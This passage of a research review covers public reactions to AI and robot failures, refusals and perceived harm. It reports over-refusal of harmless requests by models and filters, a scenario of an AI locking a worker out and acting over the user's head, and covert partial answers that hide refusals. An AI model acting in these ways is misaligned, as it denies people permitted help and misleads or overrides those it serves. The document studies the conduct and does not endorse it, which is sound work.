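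Two complaints appeared across most of the seven conversations, and the subtitle of Banks's paper combines them as "discordant non-performance". Discordance means the AI causes friction by breaking social norms, for example by being rude, aggressive or insincere. Non-performance means it gives a poor answer, avoids or rejects its job, or does something other than what the user asked for. Some people complained about non-performance even when the conversation seemed to be about something else, as in the coin-flip game, where a few objected that the AI never answered the original question.

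Non-performance therefore includes both systems that can't do the job and systems that won't. People understandably describe the two in similar terms, because a user often sees no difference, as with the kitchen robot that keeps asking about cups. But the category can't be used to tell whether incompetence or unhelpfulness matters more. Discordance doesn't clearly fit any of the four concerns, since an assistant can be capable, safe, open and willing, and still be insulting.

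Banks suggests that people may hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold other people. They expect a human assistant to have off days, but expect software to be pleasant and to work. Larger studies need to test this idea, because the sample was only 28 people and leaned liberal, and a single researcher interpreted the answers.

### When the system can act

In two of the seven conversations, the AI acts on its own authority, which goes beyond what people usually mean by a chatbot. In both, participants objected mainly to its taking control. In the conversation about the locked computer, they mentioned domination 31 times, the AI assuming powers it shouldn't have 19 times, and non-performance 16 times. When the AI went over the user's head, participants complained that it had acted without consent and ignored the chain of command. Some of the undecided thought it might have been right to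 put safety first.

Some participants found the military example unrealistic because they had never met an AI that acted alone. Another compared AI to a bag of documents that can't "reach its hands out of the bag". An AI agent can act on its own, which is quite like reaching out of the bag. Rankings from people who picture a chatbot may therefore not apply to agents, and ratings from people who have used agents, such as those Mittal and colleagues collected, are better evidence.

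### AI in general

Surveys about AI as a whole include the four concerns among many others, such as jobs, inequality and war. The website Clearer Thinking published one such survey by Travis M., in *Study Report*. In October 2025, 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half read only a short definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to get money from a parent.

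AI misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control, then job loss. The first three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12. The confidence interval for job loss overlapped with that of at least one of the top three. The possibility of AI suffering ranked last by a clear margin and was the only item with an average below 2 ("somewhat concerned").

"Misinformation" leads in both the Clearer Thinking survey and the survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, but it means different things in each. In the latter, it means a chatbot giving its user a wrong answer, which is a failure at the system's task. In the Clearer Thinking survey, it means the creation and rapid spread of false content, including deepfakes and swarms of fake accounts, which undermines public trust. A system that produces or spreads such content is often doing exactly what a propagandist wants,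 so combining the two results as evidence about incompetence would be a mistake.

The list of 16 has no item for an AI that makes ordinary errors, refuses a request or acts without explanation. The closest item to poor performance is low-quality AI content, or "slop". The list covers harm through weaponised drones, which are meant to hurt people. Privacy has no item of its own, although surveillance is central to the one on authoritarian control. The list also omits the environmental effects of data centres, as Travis M. acknowledges. In the survey by Li and colleagues, which asked an open-ended question about AI's impact, 11.6 per cent of answers mentioned the environment.

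People who rated one concern highly also tended to rate the others highly. A single factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers, and the average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48. Much of the variation therefore reflects how worried each person is about AI in general. Age, income, politics and the other characteristics that Travis M. examined explained only 8 per cent of the differences in overall concern.

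More people expressed high concern about AI's effects on society (55 per cent) than about its effects on their own lives (35 per cent). Only 2.4 per cent were more worried about themselves than about society. This may help to explain why the leading concerns in general surveys differ so much from the failures people name for a chatbot they are using.

The best evidence that people's answers depend on the question comes from one survey. When Li and colleagues asked for opinions on the impact of generative AI, the most common worries were job losses (12.8 per cent of answers), the environment, and the loss of creativity and critical thinking (10.4 per cent). When the same people then read the scenarios, errors in the output became the most common worry. This shift presumably came from the change of question, since people were answering only a few minutes later.

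### Which concern leads, by system and measure

The next table shows these results alongside those of two robot studies from the previous section. The column for the nearest concern is an interpretation, and "none" means the leading answer falls outside the four concerns.

| System | Measure | What leads | Nearest concern | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Failures named for a scenario | Poor output (27.8%) and hallucination (26.7%) | Incompetence | Li and colleagues |
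| Chatbot | Likelihood of a failure described in a scenario | Students using AI to write essays | None | Li and colleagues |
| Chatbot | Likelihood of an output, from 1 to 5 | Misinformation and unequal helpfulness (2.86) | Incompetence | Tolsdorf and colleagues |
| Chatbot | Mentions of how AI can be bad | Degrading information (25) | Incompetence, with some opacity | Banks |
| Chatbot | People who judged an example bad | Chaotic writing advice (25 of 28) | Incompetence or unhelpfulness | Banks |
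| AI acting on its own | People who judged an example bad | Locking a worker out (21 of 28) | None, though loss of control is part of dread | Banks |
| AI in general | Negative impacts named | Job losses (12.8%) | None | Li and colleagues |
| AI in general | Concern, from 0 to 4 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | None | Travis M. |
| Robot pet | Concerns named | Less human contact (7 of 67 people) | None | Bradwell and colleagues |
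| Robot pet | Concern, from 1 to 7 | Unequal access (4.72) | None | Bradwell and colleagues |
| Home robot | Topics in discussions | Safety | Harm, loosely | *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging* |

Incompetence ranks first only in the chatbot rows. One likely reason is that chatbots produce text, so most of the failures users see are wrong or useless text. A robot that lifts kettles can also injure someone, which may partly explain why safety ranked first in the discussions of home robots, though that study also defined safety broadly. People who held a small robot pet at an exhibition had little reason to fear injury.

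Neither opacity nor unhelpfulness ranks first on its own in any row. Unhelpfulness ranks low partly because few of the lists and scenarios researchers used include a capable system that refuses or stalls. The researchers' choices also affect the ranking of opacity, which usually appears within a broader category such as degraded information.

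## How do people react when a system is incompetent or unhelpful?

People think less of a system after seeing it fail. How much less depends on what the failure looks like, and a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing may barely lower their opinion of it. People often dislike a refusal even more than a wrong answer, but they seem to treat the refusal as an annoyance unless something important depends on the system acting.

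### From one error to a decision

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot expects it to drop one plate in 1,000. When it drops one in the first week, he revises his estimate, perhaps to one in 50. He then considers what the accident means for other jobs. He probably won't trust the robot to carry a full kettle, but it is less obvious what he should conclude about its ability to sort the recycling. Finally, he decides whether to let it carry on, which depends on his new estimate, what the plates cost and how much he minds cleaning up.

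People often start with expectations that are too high. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people tended to overestimate how well AI agents would perform compared with themselves. They also expected an agent's abilities to be correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which participants saw how a person or a language model had done on one task and guessed how they would do on another. Participants guessed well for people but poorly for language models. In related work, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect a language model to struggle with whatever humans find hard.

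Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used bids to measure how willing people were to use an AI tool after seeing it fail. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

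The average bid was $0.27 after participants saw the tool make one error in ten attempts, $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. Someone who cared only about the money should bid half a dollar multiplied by the probability of success. If participants bid this way, they put their chances at about 54 per cent after watching the tool succeed nine times in ten, and at 42 per cent after watching it succeed five times in ten. Their estimates fell by about 12 percentage points, while the tool's success rate fell by 40. This needn't be irrational, because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted that they could do it well. Some may also have disliked gambling.

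Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at something simple is harder to predict. The bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Easy errors did seem to damage people's general opinion of how useful AI is slightly more. People's opinion of AI therefore doesn't always match their use of it, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that measure only opinion.

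### Looking and sounding capable

Much of what people initially expect of a system comes from how it looks and talks. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, argue that people judge robots the way they judge each other. In humans, a skill is good evidence of simpler skills. Someone who can tutor a child can also see when the child is choking on a toy, but a robot tutor may be unable to notice.

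According to research that Malle and colleagues review, a robot's arms and fingers lead people to credit it with the ability to perceive, learn and act. Eyelashes and skin lead them to credit it with feelings and a sense of right and wrong. In another study, people were willing to unlock a university dormitory for a talking robot that appeared to be delivering food.

One of their examples is a robot that greets people with "Hi, how are you?" but cannot answer the same question. A robot connected to a language model can now answer it at length, which probably makes the problem worse. A robot that can explain how to help a choking child sounds as though it would notice one, but the explanation comes from the language model, and noticing depends on cameras and other software.

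Telling people about a robot's limits may not help much. Malle and colleagues point out that people don't read manuals, and that children who had seen how mechanical a robot was still treated it as a social partner. A visible failure may be one of the better correctives because it shows a limit that the robot's appearance hides, but only if people notice the failure and draw the right lesson from it.

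### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, tested whether the type of failure matters. They used three categories from the psychologist James Reason's work on human error. In a slip, the plan is right but the execution fails, as when a kitchen robot drops a plate. In a lapse, the robot starts with the right plan but loses it partway and stops making progress. In a mistake, the plan is wrong, even if the robot carries it out perfectly, as when it puts heart tablets away because it takes them for sweets.

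In the online experiment, 326 participants each watched a video of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. The researchers didn't mention that a person was steering the arm remotely. Five of the video's 11 versions showed a failure, five showed the same failures followed immediately by success, and one showed only success. Everyone then watched two more videos in which the robot succeeded.

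Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a perceived reliability score, from −5 for a very confident bet on the coin to 5 for a very confident bet on the robot. The table shows how much the average score changed after the first video.

| What the robot did first | Type of failure | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then succeeded |
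|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze for 15 seconds | Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | Mistake | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | Mistake | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | None | – | +1.31 |

The slip did the most damage and the thermos did none. But only about 30 people saw each video, and the standard errors for the failures are 0.8 to 0.9 points. The test comparing all five failures gave a p-value of 0.034, which rose to 0.068 after correcting for multiple tests. Violette and colleagues call this weak evidence. The order is plausible, but a larger study could change it.

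The thermos result arose partly because 42 per cent of participants who saw that mistake thought the robot had succeeded. The researchers therefore added the stapler and the marker pen to get mistakes that nobody could miss. The stapler mistake still lowered people's opinion of the robot much less than the slip did.

Violette and colleagues suggest that people gave partial credit. A robot that dropped a stapler neatly in the bin had shown that it could grip, lift, aim and let go, and it only needed to choose the right object. One participant who saw this wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." The robot with the marker pen got less credit because both the object and the destination were wrong. Some people thought it was disobeying, which suggests that they believed it could have done the task. The robot with the closed gripper had shown no skill.

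A success straight after a failure almost erased the failure's effect. The effects of the six videos that ended in success did not differ significantly, although groups of 30 might be too small to reveal a modest difference. After two further successes, 95 per cent of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had ended in failure still gave it a lower average score than the others (3.88 against 4.58), but both groups now rated it higher than they had at the start. The robot had simply done the job, without apologising or explaining itself. Nobody saw it fail a second time, though, and a robot that fails every few days would probably not regain people's confidence so easily.

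### When the wrong plan is the dangerous one

The lenient view of mistakes makes some sense if the only question is whether the robot can move a bottle, but less if the question is whether to leave it alone in a kitchen. A robot that can't grip a packet of heart tablets leaves it on the worktop, while one that grips well but takes the packet for rubbish throws it away. An owner who judges by physical skill will send back the first robot and keep the second.

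The second robot's failure is also harder to notice. A robot struggling with a packet attracts attention, but one that drops a packet in the bin looks like it is tidying up. The people who counted the thermos as a success did so even though they were watching a short video closely and had money on the outcome.

The same reasoning seems to apply to AI agents, whose mistakes don't show up as physical clumsiness. When an agent files an invoice under the wrong client, the filing looks as neat as a correct one. Later success could then make matters worse, because each correctly filed invoice would restore people's confidence in an agent that still confuses two clients.

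The experiment doesn't show that people would accept a dangerous mistake. The worst outcome was a stapler in the bin, and the bets were about whether the robot would complete one task, not how much harm it might do. A set of workshops in Nottingham suggests that people who consider consequences may judge mistakes more severely.

### The dishwasher robot

For *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes*, Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues (2024) ran four workshops on an imaginary robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher. Nine robotics experts took part in two of the workshops, and 16 members of the public took part in the other two. Each group watched a real robot arm stack plastic cups, designed an ideal dishwasher robot with pens and craft materials, and then listed ways such a robot could fail.

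Participants wrote each failure on a sticky note and argued about where to put it on a chart of probability against impact. The researchers converted the positions to scores from 1 to 5 and multiplied them, so the highest possible risk was 25. Participants raised 44 failures across the workshops, some of which are listed below. A dash means the group didn't raise that failure.

| Failure | Public 1 | Public 2 | Experts 1 | Experts 2 | Mean |
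|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't start the dishwasher when it is full | 1 | – | – | – | 1.0 |
| Stacks dishes badly | – | – | 5 | – | 5.0 |
| Responds poorly in an emergency | 4 | 5 | 10 | – | 6.3 |
| Breaks dishes | 9 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7.3 |
| Can't grip objects | – | – | 8 | – | 8.0 |
| Washes the wrong thing or damages property | – | 8 | 16 | 10 | 11.3 |
| Doesn't accommodate the user's requests | 20 | 5 | – | – | 12.5 |
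| Isn't convenient enough | 15 | 15 | – | – | 15.0 |
| Costs too much | – | 25 | 20 | 25 | 23.3 |

Washing the wrong thing is a mistake in Reason's sense, while breaking dishes is usually a slip. All three groups that scored both rated the mistake as the higher risk. This is nearly the reverse of the betting result, possibly because the questions differed. The bets were about whether the robot could do the job, but workshop participants also considered what would happen if it did the wrong job. The comparison is rough because the item on breaking dishes also covers other property damage that is the robot's fault.

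Cameron and colleagues use the scores to argue that researchers should consider degrees of failure instead of dividing a robot's behaviour into success and failure. They call scores below 5 benign, those from 5 to 13.9 moderate and those of 14 or more catastrophic. A benign failure, such as having to start the dishwasher by hand, might put someone off buying the robot. After a moderate failure, the owner would probably keep the robot but change how they use it, for example by keeping it away from the good china. A catastrophic failure would tend to make the owner reject the robot.

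They link these degrees to two kinds of trust. Moderate failures mostly damage performance-based trust, which is confidence that the robot can do its task. Catastrophic failures mostly damage relation-based trust, which depends on the emotional bond with the robot and what people take its intentions to be.

The case for degrees of failure is persuasive, and the bets support it, since binning a stapler and freezing are both failures but had quite different effects. The boundaries between the categories are less convincing. "Catastrophic" failures include a robot that isn't convenient enough, while a robot that physically harms its user averages 8.8 and counts as moderate because participants thought it unlikely. An owner scalded by his robot will presumably react to the severity of the failure, however rare it was, so a score that includes probability is a poor guide to how people react after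 a failure.

Many scores also come from a single group, and a mean of 12.5 can come from two scores as different as 20 and 5. The participants were predicting their reactions to a robot that doesn't exist. They blamed users for only one of the 44 failures, which was letting the robot wash something it shouldn't, such as a phone left beside the dishwasher.

### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

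According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's reluctance to use algorithms that predict better than humans do. People relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it make an error, even when it was still more accurate than human judgement. One proposed reason is that they had expected it to be nearly perfect. Another is that they assume a person would learn from errors but doubted that an algorithm could.

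Having some control seems to help. A 2018 follow-up cited in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

More recent results are mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with a sample from the military academy at West Point. In rounds where people could check the answer by eye, the public rejected correct advice from an algorithm 45.1 per cent of the time and the West Point sample 44.4 per cent. These figures don't show that an earlier error caused the rejections. In the diagram experiment, participants did see errors, but five failures in ten attempts lowered the average bid by only $0.06, a mild penalty compared with abandoning the tool.

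Other researchers have found the opposite problem, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's or follow it when it is wrong. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) concludes from earlier research that people can be averse to algorithms or prefer them depending on the context, and that experts in a field are often more averse than other people. In one study of over-reliance, an AI-simulated person made up answers to questions it had no information about, and users accepted the false answer in more than half of those cases.

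The two findings may be compatible. As Dietvorst and colleagues described it, aversion begins when people see a system make an error. Over-reliance is more likely when they don't notice the error, and errors are hard to notice in a fluent answer. If so, someone who rejects a clumsy system that is usually right could still trust a fluent one that is often wrong.

### Refusing, asking and stopping

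Refusals are failures that users can easily see. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared people's reactions to refusals and false answers. They showed 599 Americans 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law, with responses that appeared to come from an AI system. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals, with or without a brief reason such as conflicting information. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were false.

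Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2, a little over two points below the average for answers. True answers scored only about 0.75 higher than false ones, so even false answers scored well above these refusals.

Nahar and colleagues found that people preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. But participants thought the false answers might well be right. Accuracy ratings averaged 3.5 out of 5, with a gap of about 0.8 between true and false answers, so a typical false answer must have scored around 3. The finding therefore doesn't mean that people like answers they know to be wrong.

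Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable, but only when they were rare. A reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 among people who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

The refusals did not lower people's overall ratings of the system, which covered warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty gave higher ratings to the system that never refused. This suggests that most people find a refusal annoying but don't take it as a sign of a bad system. However, nobody needed the answers for anything, and every version gave false answers to at least seven of the 18 questions, which may have affected the overall ratings more than a few refusals did.

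These refusals also match the unhelpfulness concern only partly, because that concern is about a system that could do the task, and a system that reports conflicting information indicates that it can't. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines refusals on safety grounds, which are a closer match. The 480 participants imagined asking chatbots for things whose purpose could be innocent or not, such as classic jokes for a coffee-table book or to adapt into insults. The chatbot complied fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, suggested something else or gave a vague partial answer.

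Zheng and colleagues found that people reacted worst to flat refusals. Partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much. Participants played either an innocent or a malicious user, but their role affected their reactions far less than whether the response matched what they had expected. The results depend on how well participants played their parts, which the researchers could not check.

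They recommend partial answers as the best way to refuse. In their design, the chatbot gives general information without mentioning that it is holding anything back. The person with the coffee-table book may conclude that the chatbot doesn't know many jokes, or may not realise that anything is missing. Users are less annoyed partly because they can't see the refusal, so the method reduces unhelpfulness but adds some opacity.

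Researchers have paid less attention to needless questions. In the dishwasher workshops, participants complained about a robot that asks too many questions about its instructions. Cameron and colleagues call this robot "too autonomous", the same label they give one that buys dishwasher tablets without permission. They say such behaviour mainly affects whether people trust the robot, not how risky they think it is. An owner who objects to both wants the robot to ask about the right things. If it can't tell which things those are, it will irritate him whether its maker sets it to ask more or less often.

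Stopping early resembles the lapse in the betting experiment, a 15-second freeze that reduced perceived reliability more than any of the mistakes did. People who see a robot stop can't tell whether it is unable to continue, has detected a danger or is waiting for permission. For most of the participants, the bet was the only reason to care.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Unhelpfulness becomes a safety risk when somebody depends on the system and nobody else can help in time. One expert in the dishwasher workshops pointed out that a robot arm able to load dishes could also feed a person who can't feed themselves. Freezing while loading a dishwasher only leaves the plates dirty, but if the arm freezes halfway through lunch, the person may go hungry until a carer arrives. If they start to choke, a robot that stops to ask for confirmation delays urgent help.

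The public may underestimate the risk of a poor response in an emergency. The two public groups gave it risk scores of 4 and 5, while the one expert group that discussed it gave it 10. With so few groups, the difference could reflect the particular people who took part, and the published scores don't separate probability from impact. But the lower public scores fit the survey by Li and colleagues, in which few people expected a chatbot to refuse until they had read about one doing so.

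Measures that prevent harm can also make a system less helpful. Suppose a home robot receives 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. Its maker adds a filter that blocks nine of the ten, but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The robot then refuses about 50 harmless requests along with the nine dangerous ones. A stricter filter might catch the tenth dangerous request, but it would probably block many more harmless ones.

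AI systems show the same trade-off. Nahar and colleagues cite a test of factual questions in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers when it answered, but wrongly refused 57 per cent of the questions that had an answer. Models also still commonly refuse harmless requests on difficult tests. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), current models refused at most 2.8 per cent of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that look suspicious. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent. Test designers choose such prompts to provoke refusals, so ordinary users should see far fewer refusals.

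Refusals can come from a separate filter that blocks requests before they reach the model. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, such a filter caused about half of the refusals. It blocked 794 of 7,664 test prompts, 517 of which the test sets label as harmless.

A developer who reduces refusals based on satisfaction ratings alone could end up with a system that annoys people less but is wrong more often. Companies often train language models on people's ratings of their responses. If people rate a confident guess higher than "I don't know", as they did in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the training will reward guessing. Participants also did not consider the system's other answers any more accurate when it had sometimes declined to give one.

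## When do people fear that a system will do harm?

People fear harm more readily from a physical machine that works near them than from software on a screen. They also rate AI as slightly more harmful after reading about a system that acts on its own. But fear is only one factor in whether people accept a machine, and in a large survey about self-driving cars it mattered much less than the benefits people expected from robots.

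### A body within reach

Rodriguez's *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* reports that, in a 2017 Royal Society survey on machine learning, the British public was more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. Participants worried most that a robot would physically injure them, so machines that work near people seemed very risky. The researchers used the term "embodiment" to describe an AI's control of a physical body.

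That explanation makes sense, but the examples people heard may also have affected the order. The researchers illustrated medical diagnosis with a 2011 Stanford study of breast cancer, and participants came away confident that misdiagnosis would not happen. Julia Powles, a researcher at Cornell, objected that nobody had yet shown this for computer diagnosis in general. If participants had heard about a missed tumour instead, they might have found diagnosis as frightening as a household robot.

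Another reason, according to Alison Powell of the London School of Economics, is that companies present new technologies as personal, which makes it harder to see risks to society as a whole. Most people can picture a car running them over, but it takes more effort to picture what biased crime data might do to a neighbourhood.

If people fear a nearby robot because its hard parts could hurt them, a softer robot should worry them less. In *Informing robot design through early public engagement*, Fenn, Estadieu and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to draw mind maps of a robot's risks and benefits and to rate how they felt about each idea from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). Some considered a socially assistive robot, which provides care and company, and others a rescue robot, which looks for people trapped after a disaster. Everyone first read about a conventional rigid robot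 and drew a map, then read about a version made of soft, flexible materials and revised the map.

The revised maps were more positive, a moderate effect. On average, people added 1.43 positive ideas and 0.94 negative ones, and a third of them added no negative ones. Many of the new ideas about assistive robots linked soft materials to a lower risk of injury.

However, the text about soft robots had already made that link, so participants may have been repeating it. Everyone also read about the rigid robot first, and some may have warmed to robots just by thinking about them for longer. Fenn and colleagues left out the 17 per cent of participants who neither added nor removed an idea, leaving 180, which may have exaggerated the change. They acknowledge all three problems. The results suggest that people accept the case for soft robots when they read it, but they don't show that softness by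 itself makes a robot less frightening.

People had different worries about rigid and soft robots. They associated rigid rescue robots with technical faults, misuse and injuries during a rescue, but worried that soft ones were fragile and might be damaged. Softness may therefore make people worry less about harm and more about incompetence. For example, a kitchen robot with padded hands is less likely to bruise its owner, but the owner may doubt that it can hold a wet plate. For assistive robots, softness also raised the fear that lonely people would become emotionally dependent on them, which is a different kind of harm from physical injury.

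Participants felt more positive about rescue robots than about assistive ones, both before and after the revision. This is slightly surprising if people fear closeness and strength, since a rescue robot may have to lift heavy objects beside an injured person. Perhaps people accept more danger from a machine that might save their life.

### Robots on the street

A robot's shape and setting also seem to matter. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used AI to create 18 images of three street scenes in Seoul. Each scene appeared by day and by night, with no robot, a small wheeled delivery robot or a humanoid (a robot shaped like a person). They showed 25 people pairs of images of the same street at the same time of day and asked which place looked safer.

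| Choice | All trials | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 59% | 51% | 68% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 28% | 19% | 37% |
| Humanoid over delivery robot | 24% | – | – |

The humanoid made the street look less safe in 59 per cent of comparisons, even though participants had read that it was there to patrol and help pedestrians. The delivery robot did not have this effect, so a physical body alone doesn't seem to cause alarm. With only 25 participants, though, the 59 per cent figure may not differ from an even split.

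Both robots did better at night. Some participants said they felt safer with a robot on a dark street, while others worried that an unfamiliar humanoid might malfunction. Participants were asked about the safety of the street, so someone who chose the robot may have expected it to deter criminals and still had doubts about the robot itself. The images were also still, so they couldn't show any unpredictable movement that might cause fear.

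Jang and colleagues put the same question to two AI models, each playing 500 invented Korean residents. Both models usually preferred the street without a robot, and they chose a street with a delivery robot over one without in only 45 and 41 per cent of comparisons. This is the study's main result, but it describes the models. The human participants slightly preferred the street with the delivery robot.

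### In the car and on the operating table

Passengers can't get out of a self-driving car at speed the way pedestrians can cross the road to avoid a robot, so one might expect fear of harm to dominate people's opinions of these cars.

Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, found only a weak link. They analysed a July 2019 survey of 2,000 South Korean adults. Participants said how they felt about self-driving cars and about AI robots in general, and how they would feel about self-driving taxis if they were taxi drivers.

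The table shows how strongly each measure predicted acceptance of self-driving cars, with the other measures, age, gender, income and education held constant. A standardised coefficient of 0.2 means that when a measure rises by one standard deviation, acceptance rises by 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation is a unit of how much people's answers vary.

| Measure | Standardised coefficient |
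|---|---|
| Favourable view of self-driving taxis when imagining being a taxi driver | 0.279 |
| Positive image of robots | 0.269 |
| Perceived benefit of AI robots | 0.200 |
| Perceived risk of AI robots | −0.045 |

The coefficient for benefit was more than four times as large as the one for risk. Gender was also a stronger predictor than risk, with women less accepting than men (−0.136).

The risk questions didn't mention crashes, so the answers don't show that people hardly care about them. The questions asked whether a future dominated by AI robots would be a disaster for humanity and whether intelligent robots are daunting. Someone could dismiss the idea of a robot takeover and still doubt that a car will brake in time on a wet road. Park and colleagues cite other research in which people worried about how the cars would cope with bad weather and pedestrians, and a review in which public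 fear rose and fell with the number of reported accidents.

The other reason is that fear may already be part of a person's image of robots. People who saw more risk tended to have a less positive image, so a regression that includes both measures can attribute to image an effect that began with fear. Risk looks more important in a simpler comparison that doesn't hold anything constant. On an acceptance scale from −5 to 5, people who saw little risk averaged 1.76 and those who saw more averaged 1.05. The difference is 0.32 standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The equivalent difference for benefit was 0.69, so benefit was still about twice as important.

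The paper also has at least one misprint. It gives the correlation between risk and acceptance as −1.55, which is impossible because correlations can't go below −1. The intended figure was presumably −0.155, which would fit the other results.

Surgery seems at first to show the opposite pattern. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) analyses an October 2020 online survey of 1,221 American adults about three kinds of technology. A surgical extender moves only when the surgeon moves it. A semi-autonomous system guides the surgeon but does nothing without the surgeon's input. A fully autonomous robot operates without direct interaction with the surgeon. Respondents had clearly more positive attitudes to the first two than to the autonomous robot.

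The researchers then built a statistical model of what might drive these attitudes. Higher scores on their scales always meant a more favourable opinion, so a positive coefficient for physical safety means that people who thought the technology safer also liked it more.

| Opinion of the technology | Coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| It won't waste time or cause inconvenience | 0.71 | Yes |
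| It is physically safe | 0.61 | Yes |
| It works reliably | 0.53 | Yes |
| It improves care | −0.33 | No |
| Friends and family would approve | −0.01 | No |

The measurements are too poor to support the conclusion that safety matters more in surgery because an unconscious patient has a lot to lose and cannot intervene. Shen and colleagues asked two or three questions to measure each opinion and used Cronbach's alpha to check whether the answers agreed. A value above 0.7 means good agreement, and they describe anything below 0.5 as low. The values were 0.22 for physical safety and 0.26 for reliability. The value for the safety of surgical extenders was 0.01, so those questions were apparently not measuring the same opinion.

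The paper also contradicts itself about time. According to the abstract, concern about time had no significant effect on attitudes, but it has the largest coefficient in the model.

The preference for a surgeon in control is more believable because it doesn't depend on this model. But people may not know which robots a surgeon controls. Shen and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 21 per cent of 747 people thought that surgical extenders could act autonomously. Some patients may therefore fear that these robots will act on their own, though they can't.

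In surgery, too, harm and incompetence are almost impossible to separate. A surgical robot that cuts in the wrong place has both failed at its task and injured the patient. Patients who call the robot "unsafe" may therefore fear the same thing as those who call it "unreliable".

### Autonomy and feelings

The surgical survey can't show whether autonomy itself worries people, because fully autonomous surgical robots were also newer and less familiar than the alternatives. An experiment can test this better by describing the same system in different ways.

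In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments with 2,702 American adults. They wanted to separate autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, because stories about AI often combine the two. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

In the autonomous version, a cool breeze enters the room and Corion turns itself on. It abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, Corion stays off until somebody turns it on. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient one feels nothing. Participants then rated statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" from 1 to 7.

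The next table gives the effects on perceived harm as Cohen's d. The two values marked "about" are conversions from the published test results.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | 0.28 | – |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | – | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | Both | About 0.24 | None detected |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both | About 0.11 | None detected |

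Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but the effects were small. In the first experiment, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect was smallest in the largest experiment, where it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

Sentience made a detectable difference to perceived harm, raising it, only when the description did not mention autonomy. One likely reason is that people assumed a system with feelings could also act on its own. In the second experiment, those who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it had no feelings. Pauketat and colleagues suggest this explanation, but also note that ChatGPT had been released by the time of the third experiment. News about AI may have changed how people reacted to a machine with feelings.

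We can learn little about physical danger from these results. Participants rated the harm from AI in general, not the chance that Corion would hurt somebody. Corion also has no arms and mostly does arithmetic. One description of a harmless assistant affected opinions of AI as a whole, but someone deciding whether to buy a kitchen robot needs to judge that particular robot.

Corion's autonomy is also extreme. A robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own route around the furniture, but it doesn't decide to do something other than clean. People may react more strongly to a system that sets its own goals than to one that only chooses how to reach the goal it was given. The experiments don't separate these two kinds of autonomy, and most robots on sale have only the second.

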